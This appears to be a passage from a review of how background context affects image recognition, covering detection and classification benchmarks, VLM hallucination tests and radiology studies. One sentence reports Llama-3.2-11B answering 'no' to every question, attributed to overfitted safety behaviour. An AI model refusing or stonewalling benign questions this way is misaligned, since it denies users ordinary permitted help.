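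Zlotnikov and colleagues used the same design for object detection. They edited 4,952 photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset, and ran five detectors on the edited images. Faster R-CNN is an older model that first proposes regions and then classifies them. YOLO26M trades some accuracy for speed. The other three, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE, are transformers.

One group of edits rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved one object within its own scene, and a second network filled the hole it left. Another group replaced everything around the objects with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blotchy noise. The last group pasted objects onto photographs of real places.

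Detection researchers usually summarize performance as average precision (AP). They go down a detector's list of detections from most to least confident and plot precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found so far). AP is the area under that curve.

The table gives average changes across the five detectors, relative to the unedited photographs. The first four rows count only the edited object. The averages in the last row come from each detector's results on 1,079 photographs with a single object.

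| Edit | Missed objects | False detections | All detections | Share of AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | +94% | +6% | −30% | 57% |
| Shrink | +106% | −18% | −19% | 81% |
| Enlarge | −9% | +5% | +5% | 105% |
| Move | +16% | −20% | −9% | 94% |
| Plain colour | +13% | −41% | −16% | 95% |
| Gradient | +20% | −37% | −17% | 91% |
| Noise | +32% | −52% | −28% | 82% |
| Real places | +162% | −47% | −38% | 86% |

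Rotating an object makes recognition much worse, but a bus tilted by 45 degrees would be hard to recognise in any setting, so this row reflects the effect of appearance as much as that of context. Moving an object is a cleaner test of context. It had a mild effect, and YOLO26M missed no more objects than before.

Plain colours also did little harm, although they remove all context. YOLO26M missed 3% fewer objects on them than in the original scenes. Real places did much more harm, which suggests that misleading surroundings hurt detectors more than missing ones. The rows use different sets of photographs, though, so the sizes of these effects aren't strictly comparable.

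For real places, missed objects rose by 90% in Deformable DETR and by 227% in Faster R-CNN, and the other three detectors were in between. False detections fell in all five. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this pattern "prediction suppression", meaning that detectors output fewer detections rather than wrong ones.

The fall in false detections is weaker evidence that context affects the detector than it looks. The researchers chose backgrounds with no detectable objects, so that every detection would have to come from the pasted object. An ordinary photograph has clutter that can set off false detections, so a background with less clutter would produce fewer of them even if context had no effect on the detector. Less clutter would not explain the rise in missed objects.

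### How average precision hid the misses

Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its AP on real places while its misses rose by 227%. Both figures can be right if the detector missed few objects to begin with. For example, if it missed 5 objects in 100, a 227% rise would bring that to about 16. It would then find 84 objects instead of 95, a loss of 12%. AP mostly follows the share of objects found, and fewer false detections raise it slightly.

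AP can also make detectors look alike. On COCO-O, a test with natural changes of style such as paintings and cartoons, all five detectors lost about half their AP (49.6% to 50.8%). When Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the backgrounds of photographs with any number of objects, the rise in misses ranged from 24% for YOLO26M to 72% for Faster R-CNN. But COCO-O changes the objects as well as the backgrounds, so part of the contrast comes from comparing two different shifts.

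### How well an object fits a place

Zlotnikov and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), the compatibility score from the first section, to choose backgrounds that fit an object well or badly.

Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, 100 contain a bowl, 50 show a kitchen, and 20 show a bowl in a kitchen. By chance alone, one would expect $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ of the photographs, or 5, to show both. The real number is four times higher, and 2% of the photographs show both, so the formula gives

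$$\frac{\log 4}{-\log 0.02} \approx 0.35$$

With 5 such photographs the score would be 0, and with only 1 it would be about −0.23.

The real scores come from running another detector over about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with the inside of a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden. This detector may overlook objects in odd places, which would make rare pairings look even rarer. Scores computed from each of the five tested detectors correlated with the real scores at 0.68 to 0.78, but those detectors may overlook the same objects.

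### Missing boxes and low scores

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested whether missed objects had no candidate box or only one below the 25% confidence threshold. They counted every box that overlapped the object well and had a confidence of at least 1%, then split the object–background pairs into five equal groups by compatibility.

| Compatibility | Objects with a candidate box | Confidence where a box remained |
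|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In every group, the number of objects with a box fell by more than the confidence of the boxes that remained. However, the second column covers only objects that had a box both before and after the edit, so it leaves out those that the new background hurt most. The distribution of confidence over all objects is better evidence. Objects went straight from high confidence to having no box, whereas many should have moved to middling confidence if new backgrounds merely made detectors less sure. Lowering the threshold to 1% recovered some of the missed objects but left a large gap.

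A lower threshold therefore won't fix most of the misses. It is less certain that the network never formed a candidate internally, since a box with 0.5% confidence would count as absent. The pattern also weakens on artificial backgrounds. On plain colours, the number of objects with a box fell by 2.8% and the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by 3.0%.

### A peak in the middle

Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that detectors did worse again when the background was typical. They did best with backgrounds that appear with the object about as often as chance would predict, or slightly less. AP and recall also peaked in the middle. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations for familiar pairings, such as the size and lighting of a car on a street, and that a pasted car does not meet them.

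The choice of backgrounds could also contribute. A street photograph with no detectable objects has no cars or people, and a living room photograph with none has no chair or couch. These backgrounds are labeled as compatible places but may not look much like them.

As a check, the researchers scored 36,335 objects in unedited COCO photographs, using a scene classifier to label each place. Compared with the middle fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth, and misses were 29% to 66% more common. AP was also 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible fifth, and misses were 8% to 23% more common.

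So pasting can't be the whole cause of the pattern. But without pasting, each group contains different objects. The most compatible fifth may be full of books on shelves and cars in traffic, which are small, crowded and hard to detect for reasons other than context. The proposed explanation also doesn't work well here, because a car in an unedited photograph already has the right size and lighting.

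### Thirty-five classifiers in ImageNet-OOC1k

A second large experiment found no such peak. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built ImageNet-OOC1k from 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects. They removed the original object from each background with an inpainting tool, checked the result by eye, and pasted other objects at random positions. The main test used 260 of the backgrounds, almost 954,000 composites and 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP.

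The first experiments tested objects and backgrounds separately. With objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. With backgrounds alone, six representative models identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, almost nine times as many as expected by chance.

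To measure how far an object is from a background, the researchers compared the object's class with the class of whatever had originally been in the scene. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of numbers $u_i$ for each class, and an image scores highly for a class when its features line up with that list. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

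They put ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged this over them. For each background, they then ranked all classes by their distance from its original class.

Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. Between the closest and the most distant pairings, the models lost 9 to 19 points, 14.5 on average. All 35 models showed the decline, but on 76 of the 260 backgrounds accuracy tended to rise with distance. These were more often indoor or built scenes, while backgrounds with a strong decline were mostly natural ones, and the researchers don't know why.

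### Evidence that the final answer loses

A vision transformer divides an image into patches. The model that Bersch and colleagues studied most closely uses 196. They applied its final classification step to each patch separately to see which label scored highest for that patch. They did this for 75,000 composites, 57.2% of which the model classified correctly.

In 14.1% of the composites, at least 20 patches favoured the correct label but the model gave a different answer. These "found-but-lost" cases make up about a third of its errors. The correct label was nearly always among the top five answers and typically came second. By the end of the network, support for the object had spread to about 142 patches when the model was clearly right, compared with about 54 in found-but-lost cases.

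The researchers tested whether the model could have used this evidence by swapping its first answer for its second when the two scores were close, the labels were dissimilar and the patches behind the second answer formed a tighter cluster. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points, correcting about 4,700 errors and making 456 correct answers wrong. But they had chosen the thresholds using the same images. Four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points with the same thresholds. The rule also suits composites, where the object is always one compact piece, and might work less well on ordinary photographs.

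Most of the decline with distance came from errors in which fewer than 20 patches favoured the object. Found-but-lost cases explain little of it, since their share changed only modestly. The missing boxes in ContextShift are similar. In both experiments, a badly matched background mostly left the model with little sign of the object, and in only some of the errors had the model found the object and then discarded it.

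### Why one curve peaks and the other falls

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "compatible" means something different in each. Zlotnikov and colleagues measure how often an object occurs in a kind of place, while Bersch and colleagues measure how similar an object is to the one it replaced. A polar bear pasted in place of a brown bear in a forest would probably count as compatible by similarity, because classifiers treat the two animals as similar. It would count as incompatible by frequency, because polar bears are rarely seen in forests.

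The tasks also differ. A classifier has to give the whole image one label, so a background that suggests "brown bear" competes directly with the object for that label. A detector labels each box separately and can also report nothing. ContextShift's backgrounds contained no detectable objects that could compete with the main one, and its detectors chose among 80 classes instead of 1,000.

A simplified calculation, which isn't from either paper, shows why distances based on classifier weights might produce a steady decline. Let every $u_i$ have length 1, and suppose that a background typical of class $b$ adds $\alpha u_b$ to the image's features, where $\alpha$ is positive. The score of $b$ rises by $\alpha$, and the score of the object's class $o$ rises by $\alpha\,(u_o \cdot u_b)$. The object's lead over the background label therefore changes by

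$$\alpha\,(u_o \cdot u_b) - \alpha = -\alpha D_{ob}$$

The greater the distance, the more the background interferes with recognizing the object. Real networks don't simply add the contributions of the object and the background, but this distance approximates what determines which label they choose.

Bersch and colleagues tested whether the result was circular, because eight of the 35 models had helped to define the distance. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points for those eight and 13.3 points for the 21 models from unrelated families. The researchers also built a distance from three networks that had learned without labels, training only a final classification layer on top of each. With this distance, the average decline was 12.0 points.

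Other ways of measuring distance did not give the same decline. With a distance based on how alike sample pictures of two classes looked, accuracy fell and then rose to end about two points above where it started. The number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, also gave a U-shaped curve. With a distance based on how CLIP represents the class names, accuracy dipped and then recovered for most models, though not for CLIP itself. So we can't conclude that recognition always gets worse as the background becomes less related in meaning.

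ContextShift's curve also depends on how compatibility is measured. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced NPMI with the raw frequency of each pairing, AP rose and then levelled off, without falling at the compatible end. With this measure, three of the five detectors missed fewer objects on average than in the original photographs. With a deliberately meaningless score, based on the spelling of the object and place names, the curves were flat and misses rose by 40% to 126%.

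The 227% is an average that gives equal weight to equal stretches of the NPMI scale, so rare pairings at the extremes strongly affect it. For an arbitrary change of background, the range of 40% to 126% is probably a better guide.

Both experiments find that poorly matched backgrounds impair recognition, according to their main measures. The evidence that performance also falls when backgrounds are highly compatible with the object is weaker. That fall is smaller and depends on which score is used, and the unedited photographs that seem to confirm it don't provide a like-for-like comparison.

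### Flaws from pasting

Zlotnikov and colleagues normally trimmed and softened the edges of each object, adjusted its brightness by up to 15% to match the new background, and blurred it slightly. To see whether this blending affected the results, they repeated the test with five levels of it, from raw copy-and-paste to much heavier smoothing. The losses varied in size, but the curves kept their general shape.

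Bersch and colleagues recorded 18 properties of each composite, such as the object's size and position, and found that none varied much with distance. They then adjusted statistically for the object's placement and size, and for how hard each background and cut-out was. This reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so about a third of it came from these differences, mostly because harder cut-outs appeared at greater distances. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, adjusting for colour and brightness jumps at the object's edge barely changed the trend.

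These controls make it unlikely that rough edges cause the trends, but they do less to rule out a poor visual fit between a particular object and a particular scene. A pasted boat may happen to match the light and perspective of a lake, but it is very unlikely to match those of a kitchen. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this visual mismatch from a mismatch in meaning. Photographs of objects that really are in unusual places avoid the problem, but they don't hold the object fixed.

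Cropping is another way to avoid pasted edges. In *PCRI*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how well 19 multimodal models did on image patches and on full images across 15 benchmarks. They report that most were brittle when given the extra background, and that only a few, such as InternVL2-26B and Qwen2VL-72B, were consistently robust across tasks. The method matters more than the ranking because newer models have since replaced those two.

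Cropping has its own confounds. A patch can cut off part of the object or remove context that the question depends on. If the model enlarges the patch to its usual input size, the object also gains detail, so better performance may come from the larger view of the object as well as from the absence of distractions.

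## Tests on unedited photographs of objects in unusual places

Unedited photographs avoid the flaws of pasting, but they don't hold the object fixed. A photograph of a cow on a beach has no matching photograph of the same cow on grass, in the same pose and light. The beach cow may be further from the camera or half in shadow, so pose, lighting, size and difficulty of recognition vary along with the context.

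Such differences can lower accuracy even for a model that ignores context. Suppose a model recognises 90% of large cows and 60% of small ones, wherever they stand. If 80% of the cows in meadow pictures are large, it gets 84% of them right. If 30% of the cows in beach pictures are large, it gets 69% right. The 15-point gap could be mistaken for reliance on grass, but it comes entirely from size. ContextShift's check on unedited images has the same weakness.

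Researchers also have to decide which photographs count as unusual, and their rule for choosing can affect the result as much as the model does.

### NOOCh's two definitions of an unusual context

Madras and Zemel built an early test of this kind, NOOCh, in 2021. They used COCO photographs in which annotators had outlined both objects and backdrops such as grass and sky, and trained classifiers to detect whether a given object was present. They tried two rules for finding hard positives (the object in an unusual context) and hard negatives (the usual context without the object).

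The co-occurrence rule looks for things that tend to appear with an object and cover more of the picture than it does. For an object $Y$ and a possible cue $C$, it computes

$$A(C,Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{area}(C) - \text{area}(Y) \mid Y \text{ present}\right]$$

and accepts $C$ as a cue if the result exceeds 0.05. Area stands in for how easy something is to detect, because a cue that is harder to spot than the object would be useless as a shortcut. The rule finds roads for cars, dining tables for bowls and grass for cows. A hard positive then contains the object but next to nothing of any of its cues, and a hard negative contains a cue without the object.

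The gist rule uses the five captions that people wrote for each photograph. A language model turns the captions into a list of numbers, which the rule compares with the average for training photographs that contain the object. A photograph is a hard positive if it contains the object but has low similarity to that average, and a hard negative if it lacks the object but has high similarity. Madras and Zemel set the cut-off so that both rules picked the same number of photographs.

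The rules often disagree. Cows on pavement are a hard positive under the co-occurrence rule, because there is no grass, but not under the gist rule, because the picture is plainly about cows. In a photograph of a giraffe with a few white cows behind it on a field, the cows are a hard positive only under the gist rule. Cows are normal in a field, so these count as out of context only because they aren't the subject of the picture. Objects that captions leave out are probably often small or far away.

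Madras and Zemel kept the 12 objects whose hard pictures, as chosen by the co-occurrence rule, most raised an ordinary classifier's loss. They measured the chance that a classifier scores a random hard picture containing the object above a random hard picture without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The ordinary classifier averaged 0.865 on pictures chosen by the co-occurrence rule and 0.826 on those chosen by the gist rule, so the gist pictures were harder on average. For neckties, the co-occurrence pictures were harder (0.742, compared with 0.822 for gist).

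The measured benefit of group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on whichever group of images has the highest loss, also depended on the rule. It raised the average by 0.046 under the co-occurrence rule and by 0.023 under the gist rule. On Waterbirds, where birds are pasted onto backgrounds, the gain was 0.238. Group DRO needs groups defined in advance, and Madras and Zemel defined them by whether the object's strongest cue was present. This definition matches Waterbirds exactly but the gist rule only loosely. They conclude that semi-synthetic tests may overstate what such methods achieve.

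Under the co-occurrence rule, 1,539 of the 2,585 test photographs with a car are hard positives, so most car pictures count as out of context. Some are hard for more than one reason. For example, the hard positive on which group DRO improved most over ordinary training shows a tiny toy car on a living-room shelf.

### CounterAnimal and the choice of backgrounds by CLIP's errors

CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, covers 45 ImageNet animal classes. Its pictures come from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes them as unedited natural photographs. Each animal appears on a common background in some photographs and a rare one in others. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) lists snow and grass as one such pair, with polar bears on snow as an example.

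Janouskova and colleagues explain that the common backgrounds are those where CLIP does well, and the rare ones are those where CLIP's accuracy drops significantly. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise says that the dataset was designed to challenge even CLIP models. *SwordBench* (2026) instead describes the common pictures as animals in their typical habitat.

Choosing backgrounds by CLIP's errors makes CLIP look worse than other models that rely on backgrounds just as much. In an invented example, models A and B are equally accurate overall, each animal has six kinds of background, and each model's accuracy varies across them with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher keeps A's best and worst background for each animal, A's expected gap between the two is about 25 points, assuming the variation is normally distributed. B's expected gap on the same backgrounds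 is about $25\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' accuracies across backgrounds. With a correlation of 0.4, B's expected gap is only 10 points, so B seems far more robust than A, but choosing by B's errors would reverse the result.

So the size of a model's gap on CounterAnimal depends partly on how closely its errors resemble CLIP's. Janouskova and colleagues tested two newer models:

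| Model | Common | Rare | Gap | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 91.95% | 82.42% | 9.5 points | 2.2 times |
| ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet | 87.26% | 71.62% | 15.6 points | 2.2 times |

SigLIP2 matches images with text, as CLIP does, so the selection should disadvantage it more than ConvNeXt. Its accuracy still drops by fewer points, which makes that advantage more credible. But both models make 2.2 times as many errors on rare backgrounds as on common ones, so by that measure the change affects them equally, and SigLIP2 is just more accurate on both kinds of picture.

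*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* takes pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and fits a classifier on photographs in which each animal has only one background. Most of the test photographs show an animal against the background that the other had in training. This sets the correlation between animal and background in the final stage of training, so the results depend less on what the model learned earlier. However, the photographs are still the ones that Wang and colleagues selected.

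### Unexpected and missing objects in ORIC

CounterAnimal tests whether models can identify an animal in a photograph, so it can't show whether context makes them report objects that aren't there. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests for both this error and missed objects by asking VLMs yes/no questions about COCO photographs. In one example, GPT-5 misses a train in an office, and in another it reports a sports ball on a baseball field that has none.

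They began with a small experiment on POPE, an older test of whether VLMs report absent objects. They took 50 of its questions and changed the object each one asked about, keeping the photograph and the correct yes-or-no answer the same. For a photograph of a baseball field with a vehicle in view, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?" A question about a truck in a rural scene became one about a sheep, when the picture showed only a cow. Four VLMs got 96% to 100% of the original questions right and 56% to 60% of the new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

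Li and colleagues argue that low-level visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the images are identical, but the objects in question differ. A vehicle beyond a baseball field may well be smaller than the bat, and a model that reports a sheep where there is a cow may be confusing two similar animals.

Li and colleagues automated the selection for the main test. To find unexpected objects, they ranked the objects in a photograph by area and took the smaller half as candidates. They gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects and had it predict whether each candidate was also there. The questions used the candidates it predicted were absent. To find plausible absent objects, they had CLIP pick a similar photograph and score objects that weren't in it by how well their names fit, then kept the highest-scoring ones. This produced 1,000 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,000 with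 "no". They checked 300 by hand and found errors in 2%.

The evaluation covered 18 vision-language models (VLMs) and two detectors that accept any object name. The table shows the two kinds of error for some of these models, computed from the published recall figures.

| Model | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 13.4% |
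| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18.4% | 31.2% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| EVE-7B | 17.1% | 70.1% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8.3% | 44.9% |

(For GPT-5 the paper prints a recall of 88.62% on absent objects, which would mean 11.4% reported. Its overall recall and its share of "yes" answers both imply 13.4%.)

The three most accurate models missed unexpected objects more often than they reported objects that weren't there. The other models mostly made the opposite error, and much of the variation comes from how often a model tends to answer "yes". Llama-3.2-11B answered "no" to every question, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitted safety behavior.

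The four VLMs that scored 56% to 60% on the hand-picked questions scored 75% to 80% on the automated ones. But by CLIP's scores for how well an object suits a picture, the automated questions were about as misleading as the hand-picked ones for objects that were present, and more misleading for objects that were absent. So the size of the drop depends heavily on who or what picks the questions, and CLIP's scores don't explain the difference.

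Li and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions made in the same way from other COCO photographs. For each question the model wrote eight answers, and training favoured those that were correct and in the right format. Reports of absent objects fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, but misses barely changed (25.5% to 24.1%). On AMBER, another hallucination test, the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) rose from 87.5 to 90.5. Its score on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, stayed at about 69.5. Li and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, so the results don't show whether training on 600 ordinary questions would have worked as well.

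### OODBench and low matching scores

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) selected the objects in *OODBench* almost entirely with models that match images to text. They took labelled photographs from COCO, LVIS (which has finer categories) and two driving datasets, and used CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well each object's name fits the picture. An object counts as out-of-distribution for a scoring model if its score falls below a threshold or another label scores higher. About 22,000 of the final yes/no questions concern objects that one of the two models flagged, and 18,000 concern objects that both flagged. The researchers inspected samples by hand.

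Their definition covers both objects unrelated to the main subject of the picture and objects with an unusual form. Only the first kind involves context in the sense used here. Taken literally, the ranking condition flags every object in a picture except the top-scoring one, so a fork beside a pizza would qualify. In practice, the threshold seems to determine much of what gets flagged, because lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 removed more than half of the objects that both models had flagged. A low score can still mean just that an object is small, partly hidden or not the main subject, like the cows behind the giraffe.

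Lin and colleagues asked ten VLMs each question in two forms, "does this image contain" and "does this image not contain", so that a habit of saying yes or no can't raise the score. GPT-4o got 92% right on ordinary objects, 73% on objects flagged once and 65% on objects flagged twice. InternVL2.5-8B got 92%, 72% and 58%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on objects flagged twice (69%) than on those flagged once (65%), although Lin and colleagues report a steady decline for all models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Gemini's accuracy rose from 64% to 73% on the twice-flagged objects, while GPT-4o's fell from 92% to 78% on ordinary ones.

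Lin and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the scoring models by replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 in turn with two alternatives and selecting the COCO questions again. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points for the four VLMs they tried, so a quirk of CLIP alone cannot explain the results. But the replacements also learned by matching images with text, and they could easily give low scores to the same small and hidden objects.

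OODBench therefore shows that VLMs often miss objects that matching models also have difficulty linking to the picture, but it doesn't measure how much VLMs rely on context.

### Predicting which models a cue will mislead

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measure reliance on edited images and then check whether it predicts errors on unedited ones.

For every object in COCO they find the five categories most associated with it, its "partners". They then erase the object from a photograph with an inpainting tool, leave its partners in place, and ask the model whether it is there. A keyboard might vanish from a desk that still has a monitor and a mouse. As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Reliance is the difference in error:

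$$R = P(\text{wrong about the erased object}) - P(\text{wrong about an unrelated absent object})$$

The right answer is "no" both times, so the subtraction removes much of a model's tendency to answer yes, along with any errors caused by the editing itself. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

Mohammad and Younis compared this number with three sets of unedited photographs, using Spearman's rank correlation (1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated).

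- On 558 questions about absent objects that COCO scenes suggest, reliance correlated with the rate of false "yes" answers at 0.78 across 18 VLMs. Allowing for each model's tendency to say yes left it at 0.77.
- DASH-B consists of web images that its makers collected because they cause VLMs to report absent objects. Here the correlation was 0.59 across 30 models, and the tendency to say yes predicted errors better, at 0.70.
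- SCAM shows objects with a handwritten sticker that names something else. For this they measured reliance on pasted words instead of on scenes, and it correlated with the stickers' effect at 0.76 across 30 models and 0.93 across nine that had played no part in designing the score.

Reliance on a cue predicts fairly well which models that cue will mislead, except on DASH-B, where it adds less. This holds only when the cue is the same. Reliance on scenes and reliance on overlaid text correlated at −0.34 across 18 models, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

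Mohammad and Younis ranked 18 models by their error on questions about random objects, and again by how often they wrongly said "yes" when asked whether an object suggested by the scene was present. The two rankings correlated at −0.15, so an ordinary accuracy ranking cannot replace the second one.

This is what one would expect if reliance matters only when context misleads. They predict a model's error on a new set of questions as

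$$\text{error} = \text{ordinary error} + R \times d$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which the cue misleads. Take a hypothetical model with an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 30 points, and another with 10% and 5 points. The accurate but reliant model is better as long as context misleads on fewer than 20% of the questions, and worse beyond that.

Mohammad and Younis estimate $d$ with a separate detector and choose the model with the lowest predicted error. They tested this method on new photographs, with the choices fixed in advance and 80% of the questions misleading. It reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two large collections, OpenImages and Objects365. Contrary to their prediction, it made almost no difference on COCO (6.6% and 6.4%), because nearly every candidate model already answered the misleading questions there correctly.

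The reduction on the two larger collections is less impressive than it sounds, because always using the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on POPE's hardest questions worked just as well on the original test sets. The formula's advantage is that it can switch models. Over 78 varied test sets, the models selected by the formula were on average 2.2 points worse than the best available model, compared with 4.4 for the fixed choice. The detector also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from each collection. With 650 labelled questions like those in the test, running every candidate and picking the best works about as well.

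### Separating context from size, pose and labelling errors

It is hard to tell whether context caused a model to miss an object, because the object's size, pose or visibility could also be the reason. ORIC selects unexpected objects from the smaller half of the objects in each picture, so Li and colleagues compared objects in three size bands. The table gives the share of present objects that each model found, first on POPE's ordinary questions and then on ORIC's.

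| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0% → 70.0% | 89.7% → 77.7% | 96.4% → 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 78.2% → 67.9% | 88.5% → 71.7% | 94.3% → 84.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3% → 63.6% | 90.4% → 77.6% | 96.3% → 86.5% |

All three models found fewer unexpected objects in every size band, so size differences between the bands can't fully explain the drop. But Li and colleagues overstate the case when they call incongruity, rather than size, its main source. Qwen3-VL lost 10 to 12 points when the objects were unexpected, but it also did 16 points worse on small objects than on large ones in POPE's ordinary questions. The bands are also wide. The medium one spans a sixteenfold range of area, so ORIC's objects could be smaller than POPE's within it.

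Janouskova and colleagues also tested their two models on CounterAnimal photographs cropped around the animal, which removes most of the background. Combining the crop with the whole photograph gave higher accuracy than either alone, but the results from the crops alone better show how much the background matters. The accuracy gap between common and rare backgrounds was still 11.5 points for ConvNeXt (down from 15.6) and 7.9 for SigLIP2 (down from 9.5). This suggests that much of the gap comes from the animals being harder to recognise in the photographs with rare backgrounds, although a rectangular crop keeps some background and may miss the animal.

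When a model reports an object that isn't in the picture, that is better evidence of context reliance than when it misses one that is, since the object's pose or lighting can't have caused the error. But the model may have mistaken a similar object for it, such as a cow for a sheep, or the label may be wrong. Annotators sometimes overlook objects, and a test that looks for objects that fit the scene but are labelled absent will tend to select the overlooked ones. The test then marks a model wrong for correctly reporting them.

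Mohammad and Younis used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to check the questions on which at least 27 of their 30 VLMs disagreed with the label, and dropped the 835 it flagged. This removes wrong labels that count against nearly every model, but leaves in those that count against fewer models, which could still affect how the models rank.

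## Medical image tests with true and false clinical information

In medicine, much of the context is text, so experimenters can change it without altering the image. If a model's answer changes when the same X-ray is shown with different notes, neither pasted edges nor differences between photographs can explain the change. Decades of experiments have also tested whether such notes help human experts, and the results give some idea of what a model would lose by ignoring them.

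### What a patient's history does for radiologists

Radiologists usually receive an image with a request form that gives the patient's symptoms and the reason for the scan. In the standard experiment, the same radiologists read the same images twice, once with this information and once without. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles that used this design. Clinical information improved accuracy overall and never reduced it significantly. The gain was smaller in the ten articles that used real information than in the six that used plausible invented information, perhaps because an invented history points to the finding more clearly than a real doctor's note does.

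Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies and also concluded that clinical information helps, but the gains vary a lot. Seven radiologists got 281 of 350 readings right (80%) when told exactly where an injured limb hurt, compared with 253 (72%) without that information. In a 1997 experiment by Tudor, summarised in *Radiology reporting*, a history raised the accuracy of five radiologists only from 77% to 80%. Five readers of 247 chest X-rays did no better with a history than without one. Castillo and colleagues gave the studies a median score of 4 out of 9 on a checklist for bias. Small (2021), in *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs*, considers the evidence on chest X-rays conflicting. A more recent review by Yapp and colleagues, which covers images in general, also found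 that a history improves performance, according to Radiology Business.

Clinical history may help most when the image is hard to read. In a study by Mullins and colleagues, radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT scans when the request mentioned stroke and 38% when it didn't. On MRI, which shows strokes more clearly, they detected about 95% either way. But the two CT groups contained different patients, and strokes may have been easier to see in those whose doctors suspected one.

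If a radiologist is more accurate with the clinical history, that doesn't prove they saw more in the image. Someone who ignored the scan and repeated the referring doctor's suspicion would often be right, but the doctor would learn nothing from the report. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* therefore proposes two combinations to compare: the history plus a reading made without it, and the history plus a reading made with it. The combination that uses the informed reading can be worse if the history distorts the reading and the doctor then counts the history a second time.

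An experiment by Berbaum and colleagues suggests that a clinical history can improve how radiologists read an image. Nine radiologists read 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children, and the researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one. The area was 0.675 without a history and 0.745 when the history came before the image. It was 0.693 when the same history came after a first look, which was not significantly different from having no history. The order of evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule, so a history that acted only as a prior should have helped equally before or after the first look. The radiologists probably used the history to decide where to look, although they may also have been slow to revise a first impression.

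### What wrong history does

A suggestive clinical history can help radiologists find abnormalities, but it can also produce false alarms. Doubilet and Herman showed radiologists seven chest X-rays with eight subtle abnormalities. The radiologists found 38% of the abnormalities when given an unrelated history and 84% when given a suggestive one. But they also reported nine findings that weren't there, all of which the history had suggested.

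Babcook, Norman and Coblentz came closest to testing true and false context on the same image. Four radiologists read chest X-rays of children who might have bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and later reread the unclear ones with a history that contradicted the image. On normal X-rays, a history that suggested bronchiolitis led them to report significantly more signs of disease. On X-rays that did show bronchiolitis, the history made no significant difference. In this experiment, then, false context caused false alarms rather than misses. (Castillo and colleagues list the study among those that found an improvement, but their own table reports a slight fall in overall performance.)

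In *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists*, Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) had two of three consultants read each of 50 patients' scans before and after seeing the clinical information. According to Castillo and colleagues, 19 of the 100 reports changed, mostly for the better. In five cases the request was wrong, and in three of those the report became less accurate.

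Scan requests often contain errors, at least in some hospitals. At Cork University Hospital, researchers compared 250 requests with the hospital's blood test records and found errors in up to 45% of the requests, according to RSNA's *Entering Misleading Information to “Get Scans Faster” Puts Patients at Risk*. They suspected that some colleagues had entered false details to get scans sooner. An error in a blood value needn't change the diagnosis, but false details make requests a less reliable guide to the patient's condition.

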